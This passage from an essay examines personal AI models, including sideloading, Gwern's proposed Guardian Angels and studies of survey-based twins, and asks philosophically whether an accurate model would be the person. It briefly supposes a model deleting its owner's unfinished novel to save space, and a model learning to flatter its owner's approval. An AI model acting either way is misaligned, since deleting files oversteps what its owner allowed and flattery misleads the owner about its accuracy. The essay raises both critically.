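Most of the questions were also well known. Researchers have published thousands of papers about the General Social Survey, and textbooks describe the classic experiments on errors of judgment, so a model may have learned the usual results in training, before it reads anything about the participant. Peng and colleagues saw signs of this when they tested the tendency to stay with whatever option is already selected. Their twins showed a strong tendency in a famous version of the experiment, but not in one the researchers had just designed.

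The tests do not measure the fourth grade, new thoughts, because a questionnaire has no place to record an idea that its author did not anticipate. They also leave people little time to form new thoughts. Participants in the interview study gave their interview and their survey answers in the same round, and Twin-2K-500 took about five weeks. The 19 new studies took place at most five months after the first questionnaire.

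Models may also give too little weight to the date of an answer. Zhang and Ma built twins from a study that followed Americans through the COVID-19 pandemic, and added the date and recent events to the prompts. The models usually recognized this information, but their predictions did not consistently improve.

People's answers become less consistent over longer periods. Park and colleagues compared their two-week retest with Michael Hout and Orestes Hastings's analysis of people who took the General Social Survey every two years. On 108 of 131 questions, answers were more consistent over two weeks than over the longer gaps. Some of the people surveyed every two years had changed their minds, and a twin built from the first interview would have had to predict which ones in order to match their later answers.

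## Can a model predict what a person will think next?

Researchers built each of these digital twins once, from existing answers, and then scored it. Such a twin keeps giving a person's old view after she changes her mind. Two proposals try to fix this by keeping the person involved. In sideloading, people write a very long description of themselves and correct the resulting model. In Guardian Angels, a model keeps training on its owner's words and asks its owner questions when it is unsure. People have worked on building both, but nobody has measured either one well.

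### Sideloading

*Sideloading* (Turchin and Sitelew, 2024) takes the term "sideloading" from Greg Egan's novel *Zendegi*, in which a dying man builds a model of himself to help raise his son. The paper's method requires a commercial language model that accepts a book-length prompt and a person willing to write that prompt. It doesn't require a brain scan or superintelligence.

The book begins with "predictive facts", ranked by how much each helps predict behavior. Age, native language and country of birth rank high, the name of a school literature teacher ranks low, and a forgotten phone number has no predictive value. The book recommends writing down at least 100 facts, and preferably 500, with the most important first, because the models of 2024 made better use of the early part of a long prompt. Before the facts come about 30 general rules, which instruct the model to reason before it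 answers and to write out the person's private thoughts, actions and surroundings as well as their words. Chat logs supply examples of style. Old diaries go into a separate file that software searches when a question calls for it, since people also have to search for most of their memories.

Turchin, who modeled himself, then tested each version of the model by asking it about his kindergarten, his university and particular friends. When it got a fact wrong, he added facts, and when it got the tone wrong, he added samples of his writing or rules such as "be less rude". By the summer of 2024, his main file held about 300,000 tokens and his memory file about 800,000.

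Turchin estimated that the model got 70 percent of the facts about his life right, captured 20 percent of his style and personality, and produced almost no brilliant insights. He was judging his own model, and he had already written answers to the questions he expected to ask. Still, the order of the three scores is plausible, and the lowest is for insight, which the reproduction claim requires. He tested insight by asking the model for an interesting tweet. Most of the results were banal, and nobody responded when he posted them. Many human tweets also get no response, and a brilliant tweet from the model would not have shown that the insight was his.

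The model also portrayed him as coarser and more aggressive than he is, apparently because of stereotypes about his age and nationality. On hard questions it sometimes stopped imitating him and answered like an assistant, using knowledge he did not have. It once attributed his interest in transhumanism to events in kindergarten, an explanation he found logical but had never thought of himself. His finding it convincing does not show whether it was a discovery or just a neat story.

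### The model of Igor Kiriluk

In January 2026 Turchin began a sideload of Igor Kiriluk, a computational scientist in Moscow who was well connected among Russian transhumanists. Kiriluk could not correct the sideload because he had died suddenly in 2022, at the age of 47. His mother agreed to the project and contributed memories, recordings and photographs. The record came to about 4,000 pages, or three million tokens. It included 2,000 pages of private messages and 1,300 pages of scientific publications, but no diary, because he had never kept one.

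Turchin had Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, build a program that acts on its own instead of waiting for questions. Each reply takes about 25 steps. Some search the record, and others choose a mood, a bodily sensation or the behavior of a ginger cat, partly at random. One language model then plans the reply, another writes it, and the first edits it. Every half hour the program restarts itself and chooses what to do next. In its first 22 days it ran more than 740 conversation sessions and wrote nine articles.

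Early versions had trouble retaining new information. When people said that an article of his had come out months before, the program's replies acknowledged this but later mentioned finishing the article. Turchin added a file of current facts that the program updates after every conversation and reads before the old record. He reports that it still often forgets things and keeps returning to Kiriluk's unfinished dissertation.

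A close friend thought the model conveyed Kiriluk's style, slang and interests very accurately. But only his mother, friends and colleagues can correct it, so their corrections make it more like the man they remember, including whatever they misunderstood about him. The nine articles are the most interesting output because they might contain thoughts he never wrote down, though nobody can find out whether he would have had them.

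### Guardian Angels

Gwern wants each person to have a model that shares their values and preferences and does most of their work, while the person decides what is worth doing. He argues that existing chatbots can't fill this role, partly because they don't learn from correction. Their weights are fixed, so a user's explanation of a mistake is lost when the conversation ends.

Gwern's model would therefore keep training while in use. If a woman writes on Tuesday that she has resigned, the weights would reflect it on Wednesday. Researchers call this dynamic evaluation and commonly used it in the 2010s to improve the predictions of an older kind of neural network. New training can overwrite old abilities, but Gwern thinks large models mostly avoid this if the trainer mixes in a little general text, which might add 5 percent to the work. He estimates that continual training takes more than three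 times as much computation in total as running a fixed model.

The model would also interview its owner. Gwern already uses a prompt that has a chatbot read an essay or interview, think of many questions, write several answers the person might give to each, and pick the most interesting question. He finds these questions so demanding that he often needs a break after answering one. A new owner would get many questions at first, and later only a few hard ones a day.

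To decide when to ask, the system would train several copies of the model separately and compare their predictions. Suppose three copies estimate the chance that a woman will accept an invitation to speak. If they give 90, 88 and 91 percent, the system can accept for her, but if they give 90, 85 and 20 percent, it should ask her. Comparing copies catches guesses that depend on random differences in training, but it will often miss gaps that all the copies share. If the woman turns down every event in one city because her former husband lives there, and has never written about it, the three copies may agree and all be wrong.

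The last technique is to add commentary to the record. After fine-tuning, a model can often repeat a fact but not use it. For example, a model trained on sentences of the form "A is B" may fail when someone asks what B is. Gwern suggests having a language model write notes on what each passage means, along with a running profile of the owner, and then training again on the enlarged record. The information argument implies that these notes cannot add anything about the person that the record lacks, but they can make its contents easier to learn. However, if the language model records a joke as a sincere belief, the next version trains on that error.

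Biddulph (2026) took up the proposal on December 2 in *A human simulator is a minimal example of a capable, aligned AI*, expecting that "a bit of extra training" would let a language model robustly simulate any particular person. The essay offers no measurements and assumes that such a simulator works in order to discuss its effects on society.

### A gigabyte of Gwern

Gwern planned a prototype for the summer of 2026, with himself as the subject. He would fine-tune an existing model with fewer than 100 billion parameters on about a gigabyte of text. The text includes chat logs with more than a million of his messages, about ten million words from his website and its annotations, and his posts on Twitter, Hacker News and LessWrong. He could add emails, flashcards and about 100,000 saved clippings later.

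Other people probably wrote much of that gigabyte. A million messages of 15 words each take up about 90 megabytes, and ten million words take up about 60. Most of the rest would have to be other people's messages in the same chats. Those messages are still useful, because a model can hardly learn how he replies without seeing what he was replying to.

He would score the prototype on how well it predicts recent comments of his that he kept out of training. The score is objective, so AI agents could try changes and keep whatever lowers the loss. After enough rounds, though, they would be fitting the model to those particular comments, and he would need a second, unused batch. The copies of the model would also compete. They would generate questions for him to answer, and a new copy would replace the one that had assigned his answers the lowest probability.

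His larger goal is to become a hundred times more productive. He writes less than one good piece a month and would like to publish one to three a day written entirely by the model. An early sign of success would be an essay he could publish unedited after typing a one-sentence topic, such as "Why pay toilets are not a public good". He hopes the model's essays will sometimes be better than his own, and an essay he is glad to sign may contain an argument that would never have occurred to him. A model that passed this test would be an excellent assistant, but passing would not show whether it thinks as he does or can predict his thoughts.

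No results from the prototype appear to be public as of early December 2026.

### Why it helps to ask

The mathematical case for asking the person comes from imitation learning, in which a program learns to act by copying an expert. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) addresses a problem with learning from records. A record shows only the situations the expert got into, so once the program makes a mistake, it may be in a situation the expert never faced, where it is likely to make another.

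Suppose a program has an error rate of ε in situations that come from the expert's own behavior. When it runs by itself for *T* steps, the expected number of mistakes can be as high as *T*²ε. With *T* = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is 100² × 0.01 = 100, so a program that scores 99 percent on the expert's record could still make a mistake at every step.

Real cases need not be that bad. Suppose a couple take turns cooking, and a model has to say who will cook tonight. Given who cooked last night, it is right 99 percent of the time. If it has to rely on its own previous guess instead, one slip makes every later answer wrong until a second slip happens to put it right. Ross and colleagues cite a formula that fits this case:

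*T*/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(*T*+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

For 100 nights it gives about 29 wrong answers. If someone tells the model each morning who really cooked, the expected number is 1.

The DAgger method adds human corrections to the training data. One test involved steering a car in a racing game. A human drives some laps, and the program learns from them. Then the program drives, and the human indicates at each moment how they would have steered. Those answers join the training data, the program trains on everything so far, and the cycle repeats. The program's bad laps provide examples of recovering from the edge of the track, which a good driver's laps rarely contain.

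If the program has error rate ε in the situations it reaches *itself*, its total cost exceeds the expert's by at most *uTε*, where *u* is the most that one mistake can add to the cost if the expert takes over immediately. When the only cost is a mismatch with the expert's choice, *u* is at most 1, so the limit in the example is 1 × 100 × 0.01 = 1 mistake instead of 100. When one mistake can add to the cost of every later step, *u* can be as large as *T*, and the limit returns to 100.

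A model of a person will make both kinds of mistake. It can learn to recover from a clumsy sentence it drafts in her name, but if it doesn't know that she has quit her job, nothing it learned earlier will correct that. So the questions asked in training can teach it to recover from its own errors, while the continual updating in Gwern's plan gives it new facts about her.

Gwern cites DAgger in support of his plan, but its guarantee is limited by the class of models it chooses from. After enough rounds, DAgger finds a model whose error rate is close to the lowest that any single model in that class could have achieved in the situations met during training. If every model in the class would be wrong about a particular woman a fifth of the time, the guarantee allows about 20 mistakes in 100 steps, plus a constant. The proof does not show that the class contains a model that thinks as she does.

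People also find it harder to say what they would think next than which way they would steer. A driver can look at the screen and turn left. But a woman reading the fiftieth step of an argument that a model has made in her name has to say what she would think after 49 thoughts she did not have. She may reply that she would never have got there, and reading the argument may itself change her view. The theory also calls for a number of rounds roughly proportional to the number of steps. If that meant 100 rounds of 100 steps, she would have to give 10,000 answers, which would take 167 hours at a minute each.

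A model needs far fewer answers if the questions are well chosen. Suppose the longest commute a man would accept for a job is somewhere between 0 and 128 minutes. Asking about the midpoint of the remaining range each time finds his limit to within a minute in seven questions, while asking about random commutes would take around 250. But this method assumes that he answers consistently. If he says yes to 64 minutes on a sunny day but would have said no in the rain, the later questions cover the wrong half of the range. He may also misjudge himself. The interviews with a thousand Americans improved predictions of what people said, but not of what they did with money, and more interviewing could run into the same problem.

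### A test on later writing

The direct test of the reproduction claim is to train a model on everything a person wrote up to some date and score how well it predicts what they wrote afterward. No published study appears to have done this for one person's opinions or ideas. LaMP, a 2023 benchmark for personalized models, can hold back each user's latest items, but its writing tasks supply the content, and the model only has to produce something like a title for a given abstract. The 19 Columbia studies did test people at a later date, but participants were answering the researchers' questions rather than pursuing their own thoughts.

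A fair test needs a language model whose pretraining ended before the chosen date, because otherwise the person's later writing may be in its training data. For a living person, researchers can choose a model now and wait a year for new writing. Testing a model on someone who has died requires one trained only on text from before the chosen date. A group based in Zurich has trained small models of this kind from scratch, with cutoffs at 1913 and several later dates, so somebody could adapt the 1913 model to the philosopher Bertrand Russell's early work and test it on what he wrote in his remaining 57 years.

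As with Dennett, the personal model's score means little unless it is compared with the score of a model of a similar writer and with the person's own consistency. The test should also include a general model with no information about the person.

Suppose judges turn the claims in a woman's later essays into neutral questions with fixed answers. Each model answers them without seeing the essays, and a few weeks later she answers them without notes. The invented percentages below show how often each set of answers agrees with her essays.

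| Kind of question | General model | Similar writer's model | Her model | Herself, weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Views already in her record | 60% | 66% | 84% | 90% |
| Subjects new to her record | 58% | 65% | 69% | 86% |
| Views she reversed that year | 35% | 33% | 12% | 85% |

Her model closes three-quarters of the gap between the similar writer's score and her own on old views, but only about a fifth of it on new subjects. It does worst on the views she reversed, because it has learned her old opinions so well. A single average would hide these differences, and it could look very good because most people mostly repeat themselves. Small differences also take a lot of writing to establish. If exactly one of the two personal models is right on a fifth of the questions, it takes about 500 questions on new subjects to be reasonably sure that a score of 69 percent is really better than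 65.

These questions still give the model a topic. To test whether it can predict new thoughts, each model could write a sealed list of 20 ideas it predicts the woman will publish in the coming year. Judges who don't know which model wrote which list would count the matches. Exact matches would be rare, so an easier version could give the model ten theses published that year, one by her and nine by writers with similar interests, and ask it to pick hers. Guessing would score 10 percent. A high score would show that the model has learned what interests her, but recognizing one of her ideas is much easier than coming up with it.

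Most people publish nothing, so the test would need other material. After Gwern's essay appeared, one programmer began recording their screen to find out whether a model could predict which of ten posts they would click on. What people choose to read affects what they think about next, so even predicting clicks is relevant. The programmer had recorded about eight hours when they described the experiment, and there are no results yet.

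### News, chance and changes of mind

In October 1911, Ludwig Wittgenstein turned up unannounced at Bertrand Russell's rooms in Cambridge. Less than two years later, his criticism led Russell to abandon a long book on the theory of knowledge. A model trained on everything Russell had written by September 1911 could not have predicted either event.

Defenders of the claim can answer that this is a failure to predict Wittgenstein. A reasonable test of whether a model thinks like Russell would be to give it Wittgenstein's criticism and ask whether Russell will go on with the book. Continual updating would give the model much of the information it needs. But this narrows the claim to what a person would think after a given event, and someone still has to record the event. For example, a model that reads all of a woman's email will miss what her sister said at dinner.

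Changes of mind are sometimes predictable. A friend may see that a man is losing his faith a year before he admits it, and a model might pick up the same signs in his letters. The model would not have to be very accurate to predict the change better than he could. In a 2013 study of more than 19,000 people, the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson found that people at every age expected to change less in the next decade than slightly older people said they had changed in the last one.

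Updating a model helps it follow a change in a person's views, which is different from predicting the change. A model that trains on a woman's resignation letter on Tuesday can state her views correctly on Wednesday, and will get credit for knowing her well. The test should count only the first time she expresses a new view, and compare that view with the model's earlier output.

### Conflicting wishes and flattery

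A man asks his model on Monday to help him stop betting on football, and on Saturday he asks it for the best odds. A model that only predicts can give both requests a high probability without contradiction. A Guardian Angel has to act on Saturday, and it can't work out whether to help him bet just by predicting accurately that he will. Gwern suggests asking the owner, but this man's answer will depend on the day. Someone has to decide which answer counts, and that is a decision about what is good for him, which can't be settled by any amount of his text.

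A prediction of what someone will do can also be a poor guide to what they would allow. A model might correctly predict that a woman will never finish the novel on her laptop, but she would still be furious if it deleted the file to save space.

Flattery can make the evidence that a model thinks like its owner unreliable. Gwern thinks only the owner can judge whether an output is what they would have said, "but better", and people are bad at this kind of judgment. In 1949 the psychologist Bertram Forer reported giving 39 students the same personality sketch while telling them that each sketch was individual. On average, they rated its accuracy at 4.3 out of 5. A model trained on its owner's approval could similarly learn to produce a portrait the owner likes, whether or not it is accurate.

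Turchin and Sitelew also describe people starting to talk and think like their own sideloads. If that happens, person and model will agree more often even if the model has not improved. Hiding predictions until the person has answered keeps flattery from affecting a test, but it does not remove the effect of months of daily use. To account for that effect, researchers would need to compare people who use their models with people whose models only receive their data.

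### People who hear the prediction

If a person is determined to do the opposite of whatever a model predicts, the model cannot show them a correct yes-or-no prediction of their choice, however well it models them. This problem does not arise if the prediction is hidden from the person or if they do not care what it is. But a model that drafts someone's letters and plans their week regularly shows them predictions of what they would write and do.

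Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that a public forecast can still be correct when people react to it. Suppose a woman's chance of accepting a job depends on the probability the model announces. If her chance changes smoothly as the announced figure changes, at least one figure will match her actual chance once announced. For someone mildly contrary, whose chance of accepting is always 100 percent minus the announced figure, that figure is 50 percent, which is correct but useless for predicting her choice. If her chance jumps at some point, as it does for the man who always does the opposite of what is predicted, there may be no correct figure to announce.

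In his 2013 essay *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson suggested that the brain might amplify quantum states that have gone unmeasured since the early universe. An unknown quantum state cannot be copied exactly, so nobody could read such states out of a brain without disturbing them. If they affect what people decide, no machine could predict those decisions or even give reliable probabilities for them. Ordinary chance is less of an obstacle, because a model can still give reliable probabilities, so that choices it rates 70 percent likely happen about 70 percent of the time.

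Aaronson offered this as a possibility that evidence could overturn, and he thought a machine able to predict people well would count against it. He once wrote a simple program that guessed which of two keys a person would press next. It was right about 70 percent of the time, even when people were trying to be random.

Even if he is right about quantum states in the brain, his argument doesn't explain why present models do so badly. In the money games, people matched their own earlier choices more closely than any of the twins did.

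## Would an accurate model of a person be that person?

Suppose a later model does far better than today's digital twins, and predicts a woman's choices and new ideas about as well as anyone could. Some people who hope to merge with machines would say that she had begun to do so. They seldom spell out why, but the reasoning would have to go roughly like this:

1. The model shares her dispositions, meaning that in any situation it would respond as she would.
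2. Sharing a person's dispositions is what matters in being that person.
3. So the model continues her, and she survives for as long as it runs.
4. So she and the machine have become one.

Philosophers have argued for decades about the two middle steps, mostly using examples about brains. The last step is the weakest, but it gets less attention.

### Matching answers and shared dispositions

A person has dispositions for situations that never arise, just as a glass is fragile even if nobody ever drops it. Testing a model against the person therefore can't check all of them. People accept the same uncertainty whenever they trust a friend. A harder problem is that a model may match someone only because something keeps correcting it.

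In Egan's 1990 story *Learning to Be Me*, nearly everyone has a small computer called the jewel inside their skull. It receives the same sensory signals as the brain. A second device, the teacher, compares the jewel's thoughts with the brain's and adjusts the jewel slightly whenever they differ. When people are about thirty, surgeons connect the jewel to the body and switch off the teacher. They compare the jewel's signals with the brain's for a week and then discard the brain.

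At fourteen, the narrator decides that a brain and its jewel are one person with a spare part, like someone with two kidneys. Years later, he decides to order apples and watches himself order pineapples. The teacher has broken down, and the narrator is the jewel, which has never controlled anything. Seven weeks later, the man whose brain still controls the body believes he is in love, but the jewel feels nothing for the woman.

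The jewel had matched the brain for 28 years, but it diverged as soon as the corrections stopped. A Guardian Angel that trained on its owner's words every day could have the same weakness. Its makers could test for this by stopping the training of some copies, giving them the same news the owner receives, and measuring how fast they drift from her. Egan's narrator suspects that the engineers chose a trial of only one week because a longer one would have exposed too much drift. Some drift would be expected even from an accurate model, since two perfect copies of a woman would also diverge once one of them took a phone call that the other missed.

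Writing down what the woman would do is also different from doing it. If her sister died, she would cry, and an accurate model would write that she was crying. Given another prompt, the same model might write as her brother. Gwern expects a Guardian Angel to be able to imitate people other than its owner, and imagines one that learns every member of the US Congress and simulates debates among hundreds of politicians within minutes. Learning to imitate all 535 members would not make the model 535 people. If anything in it shares a senator's dispositions, it is the character the model plays when told to be that senator. Training a model on one person until that character becomes its default would narrow the gap between model and character, but the model could still play others.

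### Behavior without thought

Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), described a machine that could converse sensibly for an hour on any subject without thinking. Its programmers list every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side's replies make sense. To keep the replies consistent, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds all the listed conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types the next line. After each further reply from the judge, the machine narrows its list to the conversations that still match and picks again.

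Block concluded that this machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because a programmer thought of every clever thing it types. He compared it to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves onto the other's board. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves are not evidence of his own ability.

Block put the number of conversations at about 10¹⁵⁰⁰, assuming 100 sentences with 10¹⁵ choices for each, which is far more than the number of particles in the universe. He argued that the machine only had to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is. The example works equally well against the claim that dispositions are what matter in being someone. If the list held exactly what Aunt Bertha would have said, the machine would share her dispositions for an hour of typing, but she would not survive in it any more than she would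 in a drawer of her letters.

Block's example shows that behavior alone does not guarantee thought, but it leaves open whether any particular language model thinks. A model with 100 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 200 gigabytes, far too little to hold any significant part of Block's list, so it has to compute most of its replies from general patterns. Block accepted that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own, however clever its designers were. When Gemini imitated Amazon reviewers by reusing their old sentences, however, it worked more like Block's machine than like a writer.

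One reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. Block had already considered one difference in behavior: a machine that uses a list finished last year cannot discuss this morning's news. He answered that a castaway who has heard no news for 25 years can still be intelligent, and that the machine could imitate one. That is a fair answer about intelligence, but it does not apply to a model of a particular woman who hears the news and changes her mind about it.

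A less famous example at the end of Block's paper is closer to a personal model. A robot looks and acts like you, and its computer contains a full description of your psychology. When somebody asks the robot to name its favorite philosopher, the computer works out from the description that you would say "Heraclitus", and the robot says it. Block then replaces the computer with a tiny man who reads only Chinese and follows a manual, understanding neither the question nor the answer. He thought the robot simulated your thoughts without having any, though he conceded that his argument was incomplete and that intuitions about such creatures are easy to manipulate. In his view, whether the machine thinks depends on whether its internal states cause one another the way a person's thoughts do.

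Researchers could partly test whether a model draws on a person's memories or guesses from his background. *Personalised LLMs and the risks of the digital twin metaphor* (Annoni, Battisti and Marchegiani, 2026) uses the example of a model of the philosopher Derek Parfit, who was a keen photographer. Suppose he came to love photography on trips to Venice. A model that had read about those trips might still be guessing the hobby from his background. A researcher could train a second copy without the passages about Venice. If it predicted the hobby with the same confidence, the first model's prediction probably did not depend on the memory of those trips.

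### One percent a month

The best argument that a machine could continue a person starts from the brain and needs no record of the person. In *Mind Children* (1988), Hans Moravec imagined a patient who stays awake while a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of his brain and writes a program that imitates it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the program. Once he feels no difference, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, continuing until no brain tissue is left.

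Chalmers (2014) gives a stricter version of this idea in *Mind Uploading*. In his example, surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with a circuit that does the same job. If replacing 1 percent never turns him into someone else, then the system after 100 months is still Dave. The surgeons could also replace one neuron at a time, and anyone who disagrees would then have to explain how losing a single neuron could end a person, when everyone loses neurons all the time.

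Chalmers applies the same process to consciousness. Since every circuit does what the old tissue did, Dave goes on talking and acting as before. His experience might vanish suddenly, but then replacing a single neuron would have ended a full inner life. It might fade, so that colors turned to black and white while Dave sincerely insisted that nothing had changed. Or it might stay, which Chalmers finds by far the most plausible. He then speeds up the process from years to hours to seconds and asks how fast it would have to be to kill Dave.

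A similar argument would prove that a man who loses one hair at a time never goes bald. Chalmers sees this weakness and considers the view that survival comes in degrees, as baldness does. He thinks the pessimist's best reply concerns the intermediate stages. A ship remains the same ship if its owner replaces one plank at a time, but a duplicate built from scratch beside it is arguably a new one. Chalmers is fairly confident that people could survive gradual uploading, but says he would hesitate before an operation that scanned his brain and destroyed it.

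Even if Chalmers is right about every stage of Dave's operation, his argument doesn't show that a model a company trains on a woman's emails is that woman. The training replaces no part of her, so she never thinks with a brain that is half model. His argument also requires each circuit to do the job of the tissue it replaces, whereas the training only adjusts the model until it predicts her words.

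### Schneider's duplicate

Susan Schneider argues against the view that a person is a pattern of information that could run on any suitable hardware. Kurzweil holds this view, and compares himself to the shape water makes as it rushes past rocks. Nautilus' *Would You Survive a Merger with AI?* (2019), an excerpt from Schneider's book *Artificial You*, retells part of Robert Sawyer's novel *Mindscan*. Jake Sullivan, who has an inoperable brain tumor, pays a company to copy his brain into an android. He expects to wake up cured, but hears a doctor say that the scan is over and he can come out. The android gets his name and property, and Sullivan goes to live out his days on the moon.

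The man and the android have the same pattern, but they cannot both be Jake. Schneider concludes that having Jake's pattern is not enough to be Jake, and that a person may also have to follow an unbroken path through space and time, which only the man on the moon has done.

Requiring an unbroken path rules out survival by scanning, but it does not obviously rule out surviving Dave's operation, because Dave never leaves his body. Schneider has a separate worry about gradual merger, which is that after enough enhancement the person who remains may be somebody else. This applies to Kurzweil's plan, in which the artificial part of a mind far outgrows the rest. It is harder to state a general rule for how much change is too much, because a woman of sixty has little in common with herself at six yet is still the same person. Chalmers thinks people could survive even a complete redesign if every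 stage were continuous with the one before.

Every personal model raises Jake's problem, because the person it is trained on is still alive after the training. If the company deletes the model, she loses some software but does not die. If, as a defender might say, the model becomes her only when she dies, because it is the closest thing to her that is left, then her survival depends on facts about other things, such as whether a rival company has trained a slightly better copy. Gwern's plan is to train several copies and compare them, and they cannot all be her because they are separate from one another.

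### Survival without identity

Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that people worry too much about which copy is the original. He imagined surgeons moving each half of a man's brain into a different body. Both patients wake up with the man's memories and character. He cannot be both of them, since they are two people, and there is no reason to think he is one rather than the other. Yet he would have lived if only one half had survived, so it is odd to say that he died because both halves did.

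Parfit concluded that what matters in survival is a relation he called R, which consists of psychological links such as memories of earlier experiences, intentions that later lead to actions, and lasting beliefs and traits. He also concluded that a person can have this relation to more than one successor. He thought the cause of the links made no difference, so a machine could in principle carry them.

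This removes the objection from duplicates but requires much more of the model. Parfit called the links strong if at least half as many hold from one day to the next as in an ordinary life. Nobody knows how to count them, but a model trained on a record would surely have very few. It might contain the sentence "I was happy in Lisbon" but nothing of what the woman remembers when she reads it. Since the links come in degrees, a good model might preserve a little of what mattered to her. If she were dying, that could be some comfort, as a loyal friend or a finished book could be.

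Professional philosophers disagree about whether even a faithful copy of a person, which no amount of text could provide, would be that person. In a 2009 survey that Chalmers cites, 38 percent leaned toward saying that a person would survive a teleporter that rebuilt them from new matter, and 31 percent toward saying that they would die. Among those who explained personal identity by psychology, 67 percent favored survival and 22 percent death, compared with 12 and 70 percent among those who explained it by biology. In a 2020 survey that asked about replacing a brain with a digital emulation, 27 percent answered survival and 54 percent death.

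Gwern's definition of a person suits text much better. It includes personality, values and preferences, and leaves out life memories, the body and the brain itself, because "you are what your brain does". He calls this a pragmatic choice and argues that no other definition can compete in a world full of AI systems that copy and change themselves. He writes that if a model captures these traits, its owner can trust it as much as she trusts herself.

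This definition is a sensible rule for deciding what to delegate. A woman who wants help with her letters needs something that shares her aims, but it need not remember her first dog. The definition also fits some facts about survival, since a man with severe amnesia plainly still exists. But suppose the woman converts to a strict religion at forty and gives up most of what she valued. By this definition, a model trained on her at thirty-nine would have a better claim to be her than she does. Another problem is that Gwern's reason concerns which kinds of mind will spread, and a mind can spread without being the person it came from.

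The table shows what each view implies, assuming that the replacements and copies work perfectly.

| What has to continue | Neurons replaced in place over years | Brain scanned, copied and destroyed | Model trained on a record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A living brain or body | No | No | No |
| The same pattern on an unbroken path (Schneider) | Yes | No | No |
| Enough psychological links, from any cause (Parfit) | Yes | Yes | Only if the record holds enough of them |
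| Personality, values and preferences (Gwern) | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it is accurate |

### Copies and partners

Even if an accurate model of a person did continue that person, the two would not have merged, because a merger requires a joint system in which each side changes the other. Copying only adds a second mind. While the person lived, there would be two versions of them, with less in common every day. After the person's death, only the model would remain, as a successor.

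Andy Clark and Chalmers proposed a test for such systems in *The Extended Mind* (1998). Inga wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that it is on 53rd Street, and goes. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook. He looks up the address there and goes too. Clark and Chalmers argued that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so it is part of his mind. It qualifies because he always carries it, can consult it easily and trusts it automatically. They also suggested, less firmly, that he needs to have accepted each entry at some point.

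Something can become part of a mind without resembling it. Otto's notebook is nothing like Otto and couldn't be used to predict what he says. A perfect copy of a person that sits unused in a data center is not part of any mind except its own, if it has one. A careless accountant might benefit most from working with a system that thinks quite differently from her.

Accuracy still helps, because the more reliably a model writes what its user would have accepted anyway, the more reasonable it is for her to rely on it as Otto relies on his notebook. Otto can trust his notebook because he wrote it, but a language model produces sentences that its user has never seen, and some of them are false. A user who checks every sentence is consulting an adviser, while one who checks none may take the model's mistakes for her own opinions. The model's owner also has to keep it as stable as Otto's notebook,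 and not suddenly change it for business reasons.

In *Extending Minds with Generative AI* (2025), Clark argued that people have always thought with the help of things outside their heads, and that fears about AI repeat an old complaint, found in Plato, that writing would ruin memory. One of his examples is the board game Go. After programs overtook the best players, humans made better moves and more moves that nobody had tried before. Clark did not think every use of AI would have this effect, and he wanted people to learn which tools to trust and when.

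Go players learned from the programs, but the programs hardly learned from them. A Guardian Angel would learn from its owner's corrections, and its questions would push her to form new opinions. That would bring the two closer to a joint system. But a husband and wife can change each other for fifty years and remain two people. The philosophers Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa raised the general form of this objection against Clark and Chalmers, arguing that being connected to a mind is different from being part of one.

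A practical way to see how far a person and a model have merged is to test each one alone. Suppose a lawyer and her model together settle 90 percent of their cases well, but she manages only 60 percent alone and the model 85. The pair's success rate would fall by 30 percentage points without the model and by 5 without her. The model would then be doing most of the work, much as chess programs did once human partners stopped adding anything. If both drops were large, it would be reasonable to call the pair one working system.

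One working system could still contain two minds, or one mind and a tool. Egan imagined a fuller merger in "Closer", another story about the jewel, in which a couple have their jewels altered until they are identical and the two are, for a time, one person. Afterward they separate, because being together has become too much like being alone. Their engineers could rewrite both minds directly, whereas a woman and her model can influence each other only through words.

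### Whether "digital twin" is the right name

Annoni and colleagues object to calling a personal model a digital twin. Engineers use the term for a model of a machine that keeps receiving data from it, so a car's dashboard counts but a detailed 3D model that never updates does not. For models of people, they distinguish three things the term could mean. The model might produce answers that people who know the person cannot distinguish from the person's own. It might also have the person's information and act consistently at work, at home and among friends. Or it might do all this and have experiences similar to the person's.

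They argue that current models fulfill none of these promises. On the first, they understate how well the Dennett model did when they say experts could reliably tell it from Dennett. The experts failed to pick out his real answer about half the time. The twins' weak results on new survey questions would have been better evidence. They make a stronger case on the second promise, because any record omits so much of a person's inner life.

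The name could do harm. A son who has to choose a treatment for his unconscious mother may defer to software that talks like her, even when he has information about her wishes that the software lacks. One company that sells models of the dead promises that a person's "essence lives on in perpetuity". Mourners may grieve a second time when such a service closes. Annoni and colleagues discuss "role-playing system" and "linguistic pattern engine" as replacement names. Their evidence that the label itself misleads people is indirect. They cite an experiment in which readers preferred social reform when a text called crime a virus and tougher policing when it called crime a predator, and they call for research on how users react to different names for personal models.

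The best case for keeping the term "digital twin" comes from their own analysis. Twins are two people who differ even when they share all their genes, and nobody thinks that a dead woman lives on because her twin does. Unlike "digital self", the term therefore implies that a model is not the person it copies, which contradicts what the sellers of digital immortality claim. The engineers' definition also sets a checkable standard. Companies and researchers could reserve the name for models that keep receiving data from a living person and whose accuracy has been measured on held-out answers. This would exclude the chatbots sold to mourners and most of the twins that researchers have built from a single round of questions.
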